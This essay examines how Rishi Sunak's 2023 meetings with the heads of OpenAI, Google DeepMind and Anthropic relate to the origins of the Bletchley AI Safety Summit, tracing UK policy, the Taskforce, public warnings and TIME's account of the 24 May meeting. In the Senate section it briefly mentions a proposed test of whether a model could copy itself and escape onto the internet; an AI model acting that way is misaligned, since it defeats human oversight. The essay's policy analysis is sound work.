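# Rishi Sunak's 2023 meetings with AI lab leaders and the origins of the Bletchley summit

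## Where did British AI policy stand before the lab leaders came to Downing Street?

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. It was the first global summit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and was followed by summits in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it in June 2023, two weeks after he met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street on 24 May: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

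The closeness of the dates suggests that the three men may have talked Sunak into it. Whether they did depends partly on where his government stood before they arrived. They had less persuading to do if ministers were already worried about extreme risks or already wanted to host the world's talks on AI.

### The labs and the frontier

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and it makes a rival family of models called Claude. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company that Hassabis co-founded and Google later bought. Its headquarters are still in London, which Sunak liked to mention. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said Google had brought its whole AI division together in Britain, led by a Briton. But its owner was still American. Billy Perrigo observed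 in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that Britain has very little legal power over the world's leading AI companies, so it mostly had to ask them for what it wanted.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. The term excludes specialised systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. For the Bletchley summit, the government wanted a definition that would not become outdated, so it counted highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Seger (2024) quoted that wording in *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, a briefing for a policy roundtable, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main companies with enough money to work at the frontier. By her figures, OpenAI received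 $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023, while the best-funded British AI company raised $200 million.

In the spring of 2023 officials mostly used another term, "foundation model". A developer trains a foundation model on a huge amount of data, and other people can then adapt it to many tasks. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model for text. The frontier models of 2023 were all foundation models, but many other foundation models were far less advanced. Frontier models were awkward for governments because nobody, including the companies, could fully predict what a new model would be able to do before building it.

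Britain's AI strategy predated ChatGPT. Published in 2021, it set out a ten-year plan to make the country an "AI superpower", mainly through research money, skills and business adoption. ChatGPT got senior ministers talking about language models, and they talked first about the risk of Britain falling behind. In his March 2023 Budget speech, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cited ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard as proof of the technology's power, according to *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), a summary by the trade association techUK. The Budget put about £900 million into computing, for a supercomputer and an AI research facility.

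The worry that Britain was falling behind slightly predated the excitement over ChatGPT. In December 2022 the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised the government since 2019, drafted a memo on language models. *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022) warned that Britain was "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies" and recommended that it build a national capability. The draft mentions GPT-3, a model from 2020, but not ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably drew attention to the idea rather than inspiring it. The council also feared that hostile states would use language models to spread disinformation, write malicious code or even unmask undercover agents, but it treated these as dangers from other people's models and proposed a British model as the remedy.

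### The white paper

On 29 March 2023 the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which in Britain is a statement of intended policy that often comes before a bill. It proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and equality, would each apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and get redress. The principles would have no legal force. Ministers expected eventually to require regulators to take account of them, but could choose not to if the voluntary version worked. A government team would look for risks that no single regulator covered.

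The government planned to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot that poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. This approach is sensible for most software but works less well for frontier AI, where part of the concern is what a model can do before anyone has settled on a use for it, and where developers are best placed to fix faults. Officials recognised the problem in the white paper, writing that language models were unlikely to fall squarely under any one regulator and that a defect in a foundation model could spread quickly to every product that relied on it. They raised the idea of tracking the computing power that developers use for training, and perhaps making them report models above a certain size. But they concluded that specific rules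 for foundation models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation.

The document's examples favour benefits over dangers, although the numbers are similar, with seven opportunities in one box and six risks in another. The opportunities come largely from real work, including the first image of a black hole and trials of AI in breast cancer screening. The risks are invented scenarios, and most are modest in scale, such as an assistant passing on dangerous advice it found online or a lender's software treating applicants unfairly. Disinformation that weakens democracy is among the most serious. Elsewhere in the document, risk matters largely because it could reduce public trust, and without trust people and firms would be slow to adopt AI.

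In a box about how the new central team would assess risks, the UK government briefly raised human extinction, listing "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (AI that could match people in all areas) among risks of high impact and low probability. In the next paragraph, it explained that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Verdict (2023), a technology news site, therefore overstated the case when it reported that Sunak had at first "disregarded" the dangers of AI. The government had already listed extreme risk as something to monitor, though it had no policy for it.

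Part of the reasoning came from Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who warned against rushing in his review of technology regulation that March. He also gave Britain 12 to 24 months to take the lead, as Research Professional News' *Chancellor responds to review from Patrick Vallance* reported. At a Politico event in April, an interviewer asked Hunt, who had commissioned the review, whether he agreed with Elon Musk, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Hunt accepted that people could misuse the technology, but he did not think a country could opt out. "I think we have to win the race", he said, according to City A.M.'s *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses*, and he added that Britain should be very smart about how it regulated. He saw AI as an answer to the country's weak productivity and growth, HuffPost UK's *Jeremy Hunt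 Dismisses Fears AI Will Lead To Mass Jobs Losses* reported.

Critics thought the light-touch approach was a mistake, mostly for reasons that had little to do with extinction. One worry was that existing regulators lacked the powers to oversee AI. Hayward (2023) explained another in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. The European Union was close to finishing its own AI law, and its market was so large that companies might follow EU rules everywhere. If they did, Britain would gain nothing from its looser rules.

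### The Taskforce

The government also wanted to build up Britain's own AI capability. It first announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023, in its *Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, a paper on security and foreign policy that treats science and technology as a source of advantage over rival states. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the Taskforce's first job was to produce a mission for "advancing the UK's AI capability". Some supporters hoped it would lead to a British language model. Adrian Joseph of the telecoms company BT, who sat on the AI Council, had told MPs a month before the announcement that the country was in an "AI arms race" and should invest in its own language models.

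On 24 April, the UK government announced £100 million for a new AI taskforce. In the press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers said they had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, the unit that secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. It would work in a similar way, with an outside expert leading people from government and industry and reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. During the search for this chair, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the government's new agency for high-risk research, would advise the two ministers. The £100 million was for foundation model infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

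This first remit included safety. The UK government wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", and Donelan went further, calling safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop and promising that the Taskforce would make them its priority. That was a month before the lab leaders came to Downing Street, which is evidence against the idea that they introduced the subject. But Donelan wanted models to be safe so that the public and businesses would trust them enough to use them, an aim that fitted with a programme for getting AI into hospitals and schools. The press release contains nothing about systems that might escape human control.

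One can follow the change of emphasis through the official descriptions of the Taskforce over the next two months:

- On 22 May Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, described it to MPs in the House of Commons' *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) debate. He put building capability first, important uses second, and leadership in safety and reliability third.
- On 24 May, after the Downing Street meeting, the UK government (2023) still linked the Taskforce to capability and better public services. The statement also gave it the job of advancing approaches to AI safety that would "inform international approaches".
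- On 18 June the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the coming months would be safety research in the run-up to the summit, and the Taskforce would "look at the risks surrounding AI".

The budget was still the original £100 million. In November the body became the AI Safety Institute, with the task of testing new models, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. So safety was a condition of adoption from the start, and it became the main focus some time between late April and mid-June. Those weeks include the Downing Street meeting, a public statement by AI scientists and executives about the risk of extinction, and the announcement of the summit. The dates alone don't establish which of these caused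 the change.

Some of the ideas behind Bletchley were already circulating in Westminster. In April the AI Council sent the government a second paper, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), which listed seven functions that a national capability should perform. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing models before anyone deployed them. None of the five people who prepared the paper ran a frontier lab. They did not explain how the government would obtain unreleased models, which only the labs could provide, and they were concerned with harms such as bias, false information and lost jobs. Still, the government could have got the idea of state testing from the council rather than from Altman, Hassabis or Amodei.

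The proposal that Britain should bring other countries together also predated the lab leaders' visit. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons on 22 May that he had written to ministers in late April asking them to do more to convene the United States, Canada and, as far as possible, China on the safe testing of the most advanced AI. The Bletchley summit, which China attended, was close to what he had asked for. Jones also called the government's domestic approach "not fit for purpose". Scully replied at length about the international bodies through which Britain already worked on AI, including the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe.

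"U-turn", Verdict's term for what came next, is too strong for domestic regulation. The King's Speech that November, which listed the government's planned laws, made only a minor reference to AI, as Seger noted. The government had said in March that it wanted to lead the global conversation about AI, so its wish to host a summit is not very surprising. The summit's subject is harder to explain. In the white paper, extreme risk was one item for a monitoring team to watch, yet within ten weeks the government had announced a world summit on the gravest dangers of AI.

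## What did the lab leaders warn of in spring 2023, and what did they ask for?

In the ten weeks between the white paper and the announcement of the summit, the heads of the three frontier labs went from warning about AI in fairly general terms to signing a statement that it might cause human extinction. They also suggested remedies, though Altman suggested far more than Hassabis or Amodei. If one of those remedies was a summit, they deserve much of the credit for Bletchley; otherwise, their influence must have been less direct.

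Developer advocacy, meaning what lab leaders did to move governments, took four forms that spring:

- Public warnings, in interviews, speeches and testimony. A warning can make a government worry about something without telling it what to do.
- Private meetings with politicians and officials. These may have mattered most, and outsiders know least about them.
- Policy proposals, meaning requests for a particular law, budget or institution.
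- Endorsements, where a lab leader put his name to something that other people had written.

A request for a summit would count as a policy proposal, whether a lab leader made it publicly or in a meeting.

### The pause letter

The first big warning of the spring came from outside the labs. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. It said governments should impose a pause if the labs wouldn't stop. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit compliance.

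The signatories also asked for other measures, including new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They did not ask governments to hold a summit.

More than 1,000 people signed the letter early on, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Quebec research institute Mila and whose work helped make modern AI possible, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The British government happened to publish its white paper on the same day. An interviewer asked Jeremy Hunt about the letter in April.

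The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign the letter, and they rejected a voluntary pause, according to Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, an Associated Press report. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). The letter had already cited a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter endorsed this and added, "That point is now." On paper, at least, both OpenAI and its critics accepted that labs might need to slow down at some point, but they disagreed about when.

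### Hassabis and Amodei

Hassabis gave his best-known warning in an interview that TIME published in January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", he said. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dated the conversation to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He urged competitors to be more careful and asked nothing of governments.

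He did much the same at a Wall Street Journal conference on 2 May. Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence might be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" and that progress might accelerate. He wanted developers to proceed cautiously, using controlled experiments to learn what their systems were doing. He also assured the audience that DeepMind's work would not endanger civilisation any time soon, since its priority for now was to put AI into more products. Again he proposed no law or institution. He had said little in public about what the rules should be when he went to Downing Street three weeks later to discuss regulation.

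Amodei had said even less publicly in his own name, and Anthropic mostly made its case as a company. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, that its founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. Jack Clark, who led its policy team, conceded in an online discussion of that post that the team hadn't spent much time publicly explaining its work (Clark, 2023).

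Anthropic did make one detailed proposal before the summer. *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, published on 20 April 2023, asked the US Congress to raise funding for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that develops methods of measurement, by $15 million over the previous year. NIST had requested $5 million of that. Anthropic argued that regulators cannot set a safety threshold without a way of measuring whether a model meets it. There were no agreed methods for assessing the newest systems, whose abilities sometimes appeared abruptly as developers trained larger versions. With more money, NIST could standardise the tests and build testbeds, which are facilities for trying models out.

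Anthropic said bolder ideas, including a pause, had some merit, but it called its own plan "shovel ready". "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild", Clark told a reporter, according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. The request was small, and the £100 million that Britain announced for its Taskforce four days later had a much wider purpose. Still, Anthropic's idea of a state body that measures what models can do was close to what the Taskforce eventually became, and closer than anything Altman proposed in May. British officials wouldn't have needed Anthropic to suggest it, because the AI Council recommended a "proving ground" for models in the same month.

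### Altman in the Senate

On 16 May Altman was much more specific when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In his opening statement, he suggested that the United States might require developers to obtain licences and carry out tests before developing or releasing models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and a critic of the industry.

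Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him on this, comparing AI to nuclear power, where a commission licenses plants and controls how companies build them. Altman agreed that AI should have a similar agency, with the power to take a licence away. When Senator John Kennedy asked for details, Altman added that models should have to pass safety tests before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit the results.

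Altman wanted a new regulator to license the technology itself, which conflicted with British policy that spring. Ministers had just decided against a new regulator and in favour of regulating the uses of AI. Montgomery's position was much closer to the white paper. She wanted rules for particular uses, with the strictest for the riskiest, and when Graham asked whether America needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, which astonished him. IBM would have been more helpful than OpenAI to a government seeking a big technology company's support for light-touch regulation.

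Marcus raised the idea of an international agency before Altman did, and had already suggested one in *The Economist*. Altman then asked to speak in support, and cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not secretly using them to make weapons. He admitted that the idea sounded naive but thought it could work, because training a frontier model takes scarce chips and the United States has a lot of power over the companies involved. Under his plan, the United States would set standards first, and other countries would have to cooperate. Britain had no special part in it. Later he told Graham that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some set of controls had global effect. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) summed up his request as "a U.S. or global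 agency", and he was not much more specific than that.

Altman's famous warning at the hearing was also fairly vague. After Altman answered a question about jobs, Marcus pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman replied that he feared the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction in that answer. The senators asked a lot about elections, songwriters' copyright and local newspapers, and Altman called the manipulation of voters one of his greatest concerns.

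Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. At the hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, thanked OpenAI and IBM for also meeting senators privately. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris that month, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Sunak was not the first leader they talked to about regulating AI, but the White House meeting did not lead to an American summit.

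### OpenAI's international agency

Six days after the hearing, and two days before he went to Downing Street, Altman set out his international ideas in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. By superintelligence they meant future systems "dramatically more capable" than even artificial general intelligence. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest companies. They argued that the world could not wait for something to go wrong before reacting, because the dangers might include "existential risk".

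They suggested that the leading developers coordinate, for example by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI's capabilities grew each year. The pause letter had quoted a similar OpenAI passage about limiting growth in computing power instead of capability. They also suggested that researchers find a technical way to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do.

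The remaining suggestion, which got the most attention, was that the world would "eventually" need something like the IAEA for the most advanced projects. This international authority would oversee any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find such projects. The authority would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries.

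Under the proposal, the move to an agency would be gradual. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put it into law. The proposal did not explain how governments would negotiate the agency, who should convene the talks or when they should start.

They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build weaker models without licences or audits. They thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. Stopping the development of superintelligence, they believed, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. They intended to build superintelligence themselves and proposed that it be subject to oversight.

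### The extinction statement

On 30 May, six days after the Downing Street meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it, including all three lab leaders. The warning was far graver than the one Altman had given the Senate.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, organised the statement, and David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helped push for it. The organisers first shared it with a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Roose reported, and it then reached the labs, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei endorsed a statement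 that people outside the labs had initiated, and their names made it much more newsworthy.

Hendrycks deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. The signatories disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how to respond to them, and he didn't want to present "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Krueger, for example, said he was not committed to one particular kind of risk and could see many ways for things to go badly. Hayward thought the statement's brevity showed how deeply the signatories were divided about where the technology was heading, and suspected that they would not all have signed anything longer.

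The statement contains no proposal. It was meant to make the fear of extinction from AI respectable. Hendrycks told Roose that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private, and in their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers hoped to widen the range of views that people could state publicly without seeming extreme. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may suggest a remedy, since governments deal with both partly through international bodies and treaties. Hendrycks made this explicit in the press release, where he wrote that reducing the risk would "require global action" on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war. But he didn't propose a summit, and he ran a nonprofit, not a frontier lab.

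None of Meta's leaders signed, and neither did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

### The scientists

Descriptions of the signatories varied. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", while the New York Times used the headline "Industry Leaders Warn". The Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023) called the signatories "350 global AI experts". Sunak told Sky News in June that "the creators themselves" had compared the risks to nuclear war and pandemics, according to City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC*. He could have meant the executives, the scientists or both.

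Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell were as prominent in the warnings as the executives, but none of them ran a frontier lab. Hinton had left Google at the start of May to speak more freely about the dangers. Bengio was a professor in Montreal. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and the pause letter cites his 2019 book on controlling AI, *Human Compatible*.

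The scientists and executives who signed the extinction statement agreed about the danger, but not always about what to do. Bengio had called for labs to immediately stop training larger models, while Altman wanted to continue under licence. To follow Bengio's advice in full, a minister would have had to stop that training at the companies whose leaders Sunak invited to Downing Street.

The division between the scientists and the labs isn't exact. Hinton had worked for Google until a few weeks earlier, and many of the researchers who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, such as Sutskever, still worked for the labs. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, and the statement lists him and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures".

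The British government was also hearing the warning from people with no AI products to sell, and would have kept hearing it if the executives had said nothing. The executives' warnings were strange because their companies were racing to build the technology they said posed grave risks. Unlike professors, the executives could also offer governments access to their models.

### No public request for a summit

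None of the three lab leaders is on record as publicly asking for a summit of governments before Sunak announced one. Altman came closest by proposing an international agency. Governments would have had to negotiate to create it, and a summit would have been a reasonable place to begin, but he did not suggest one. Hassabis and Amodei had proposed nothing international in their own names, though both had signed a one-sentence statement that included the word "global".

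British officials did not adopt Altman's idea as it stood either. Government sources told the Guardian at the end of May that a new international organisation was not realistic.

The public calls for Sunak to host a summit that month came from politicians. *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI*, a Daily Mail story of 27 May, reported that his own MPs were pressing him to host one every year (Churchill, 2023). Darren Jones, an opposition MP, had asked ministers for something similar in April. A lab leader may have suggested a summit to Sunak privately, but there is no sign of this in the public record of that spring.

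### Did they mean it?

Plenty of people thought the executives were warning about AI in order to promote it. Meyer suspected that lab leaders such as Altman liked the extinction statement precisely because it had no detail. It made their technology sound powerful and committed them to nothing that might limit what they did next. Other critics complained, in the Associated Press report, that such warnings hyped the companies' products and distracted from rules to deal with existing harms. Emily Bender, a linguist, wanted people to worry about the "real harms" that corporations were doing in the name of AI and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. (The drafters of the pause letter had cited a paper of hers on the dangers of large language models.)

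OpenAI's post on superintelligence is better evidence for the charge than the extinction statement. The post called for strict oversight of systems that did not yet exist and much lighter treatment of systems like the ones OpenAI was already selling. A company might propose this to look responsible without disrupting its business.

A common variant of the charge, that the big labs wanted regulation to keep out smaller competitors, fits the record less well. OpenAI proposed exempting weaker models, including open-source ones. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman told the Senate oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. Licences could still make it harder for a newcomer to reach the frontier. But Altman also took a large risk for someone seeking publicity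 when he agreed, under oath, that an agency should be able to take away a company's licence and put it out of business.

The three men had these fears before they had much to sell, which is the main answer to the sceptics. Alan Eustace, the Google executive who led the company's first visit to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis raised the long-term dangers in their first conversation, when DeepMind's main exhibit was a program that played the video game Breakout. Hassabis turned down a larger offer from Facebook, he said, partly because Google would accept DeepMind's ethical limits on the use of its technology. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was the first author of a widely read 2016 paper on how AI systems might cause accidents,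 though it was about safety engineering, not extinction.

That history makes it very unlikely that they invented the danger as a marketing device in 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they chose their remedies disinterestedly. TIME also reported that DeepMind's ethics board had debated whether to publish Chinchilla, a more efficient method for training language models, because less scrupulous companies might use it. DeepMind published it anyway, partly on the grounds that others already knew. All three men believed that AI might be catastrophic and went on building it as fast as they could. They probably believed their own warnings and also favoured regulation that their companies could accept.

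Their later positions on regulation differed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down, Fortune (2025) reported. That is hard to reconcile with his welcoming a licensing agency two years earlier, although he could reply that he had only ever wanted good regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed in June 2026 that governments should have legal power to block dangerous models, with fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A month later Hassabis, who had lacked a concrete plan in 2023, proposed a standards body modelled on the one that polices Wall Street brokers, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The labs would show it their models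 up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.

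## What happened at the Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023?

If a lab leader asked Sunak for a summit, he did it in private, and the obvious occasion was the evening of Wednesday 24 May, when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met him in Downing Street. The government published a joint statement the same day, which is reliable but contains few details. In January 2025, TIME's Billy Perrigo reconstructed the conversation with help from people who knew about it. His account has many more details, including an invitation to a summit, but one of them is inconsistent with the dates.

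### The joint statement

The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is seven short paragraphs, mostly reporting what Sunak told his guests. He called AI the defining technology of our time, defended the white paper as a deliberately "agile response", and talked about using AI to improve public services. Chloe Smith, standing in as technology secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, joined the meeting.

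Only one paragraph of the statement describes the discussion in much detail. Sunak and the three chief executives discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps that the labs were considering, and how countries might cooperate on safety and regulation. The statement doesn't record who brought up existential threats or how long anyone spent on them, so it's unclear whether the executives were warning Sunak or he was questioning them about his own worries.

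The lab leaders' promises were vague. They agreed to work with the government and to work "closely" with the Taskforce. The statement does not mention a summit or model access, meaning permission for government testers to examine the labs' models. The nearest it comes to suggesting a summit is Sunak's remark that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion about guardrails. But he added that this would build on work already under way in other international forums, which if anything suggests he was not planning to start a new one.

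These omissions are weak evidence. Both sides presumably had to accept the wording, and negotiators tend to leave out anything unsettled, confidential or due for a bigger announcement. Sunak was about to visit President Biden in Washington and may have wanted to save some news for the trip. The statement didn't mention one important agreement, the three labs' commitment to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, which Sunak announced on 12 June. They may have agreed to that on 24 May, as TIME reported, or in the weeks that followed. Someone could also have mentioned a summit at the meeting without it appearing in the statement.

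### TIME's account

In Perrigo's account, the meeting began with a photo opportunity in Sunak's private office. The visitors then went next door to the cabinet room, where Sunak and his officials sat across the table from the three executives and some of their advisers. After a polite conversation about what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his guests by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He said he was worried by a declaration they had signed that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war, and asked why they had signed it. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

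In TIME's account, Sunak raised the dangers, issued the invitation and asked for the access, and no lab leader suggested a summit. If that is right, the three men did not persuade him at the meeting to hold one, though they could have influenced him earlier through the warning he was asking about.

The sourcing is decent but not perfect. TIME attributed the question about the declaration to "two people with knowledge of the meeting", who may or may not have been in the room. The next sentences, about the summit and model access, have no attribution, so readers have to assume that the same people supplied them. The article appeared nearly 20 months after the meeting. It's impossible to tell whether the two people worked for the government or for a lab, and the story would have suited either. Former Downing Street staff would want Sunak to look bold, while lab employees might want people to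 know that their bosses hadn't come to lobby him.

The subject of risk is unlikely to have surprised the visitors. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), the official list of his outside meetings, gives the purpose of this one as "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development". The government publishes these lists months later, so an official may have written the entry with hindsight. But there were other signs at the time. UKTN's *Rishi Sunak talks AI regulation with Sam Altman and other CEOs* reports that Sunak had talked about "guardrails" for AI at the G7 summit in Japan a few days before. LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023), a Press Association report from the night of the meeting, noted that he had been "hardening his tone". Altman had published an essay on the existential risk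 of superintelligence two days earlier, and DeepMind had met Sunak in April to discuss the risks of frontier AI, among other things. Perhaps the visitors were surprised by how abruptly he changed the subject, or by how direct his questions were.

### The problem with the dates

The declaration in TIME's account is clearly the extinction statement, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so Sunak could not yet have read about it in the news. He announced the summit two weeks after the meeting and promised only that it would take place in the autumn. The government named the November dates in August.

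The invitation is easier to explain than the question about the declaration. Prime ministers often invite people to events before telling the press, and Perrigo may have added the month to help his readers.

Sunak might have heard about the extinction statement before it was published. It had already circulated among experts and inside the labs, so all three lab leaders may have signed it by 24 May, and anyone who had seen it could have told Downing Street. If so, the statement influenced Sunak before the public knew it existed, and the credit belongs partly to the executives who signed it and partly to the outsiders who organised it.

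His behaviour on 30 May counts somewhat against this. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he retweeted the statement that day and told broadcasters he wanted people worried by "the reports" to be reassured. He mentioned meeting the chief executives "last week" but described the meeting as a discussion of guardrails and of what type of regulation would keep people safe. If he had already challenged three of the most famous signatories about the statement, this was the ideal moment to say so, though he may have kept quiet because the meeting was private.

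He might also have asked about a different document. In an essay of 22 May, Altman and two colleagues had compared superintelligence with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. That is fairly close to "pandemics and nuclear war", so someone recalling the conversation in 2024 could easily have substituted the much more famous statement. But Hassabis and Amodei hadn't signed the essay, so this would explain a question to Altman better than a question to all three. The pause letter is less likely, because Altman and Hassabis had refused to support it.

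Or the sources may have confused several occasions. On 12 June Sunak appeared with Hassabis at London Tech Week. Asked there whether AI posed an existential risk, Sunak replied that some people put the risks "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war", as The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported. Google DeepMind was also a guest at a Downing Street dinner for technology companies that day. A source could have remembered part of one of those conversations as having happened at the better-known 24 May meeting. Perrigo could also have made the connection himself, if his sources told him only that Sunak had asked the executives about their warnings.

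Two people are less likely than one to misremember the same detail, although they might have compared notes. The official list also shows no other meeting between Sunak and all three labs that spring, so there is no obvious other time when the question could have been asked. If memories did merge, TIME's account is unreliable on the order of events. The extinction statement might have affected Sunak only after it was published and widely reported, and he might not have invited the lab leaders to a summit until June. In that case, the public warning would matter more than the private meeting.

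If Sunak did invite the three men to a summit on 24 May, he or his staff must have had the idea before the meeting, so it can't have come from anything the visitors told him that evening. The labs could still have influenced him earlier, as two of the three had met him that year. Their answer to the invitation may also have mattered, since a summit on frontier AI would have looked rather unconvincing without the companies that build it. Sunak may have been checking that they would come before he committed himself. If so, they helped to make the summit possible, although the idea wasn't theirs.

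The joint statement confirms that the meeting covered existential threats, and Sunak probably did press the lab leaders about them. A merged memory or a loose paraphrase seems slightly more likely to me than early knowledge of the extinction statement, mainly because of how he talked on 30 May. The invitation is plausible, but TIME is the only source for it. No version includes a lab leader proposing a summit.

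### The official record of contacts

British ministers publish a list of their outside meetings every quarter. Each entry gives the date, the organisations involved and a few words on the purpose, but not what anyone said. The table draws on the lists for Sunak, including the UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023). It also draws on two UK Government lists for other ministers, *DSIT ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023), which covers the technology department, and *Cabinet Office ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023).

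| Date in 2023 | Who met | Recorded purpose |
|---|---|---|
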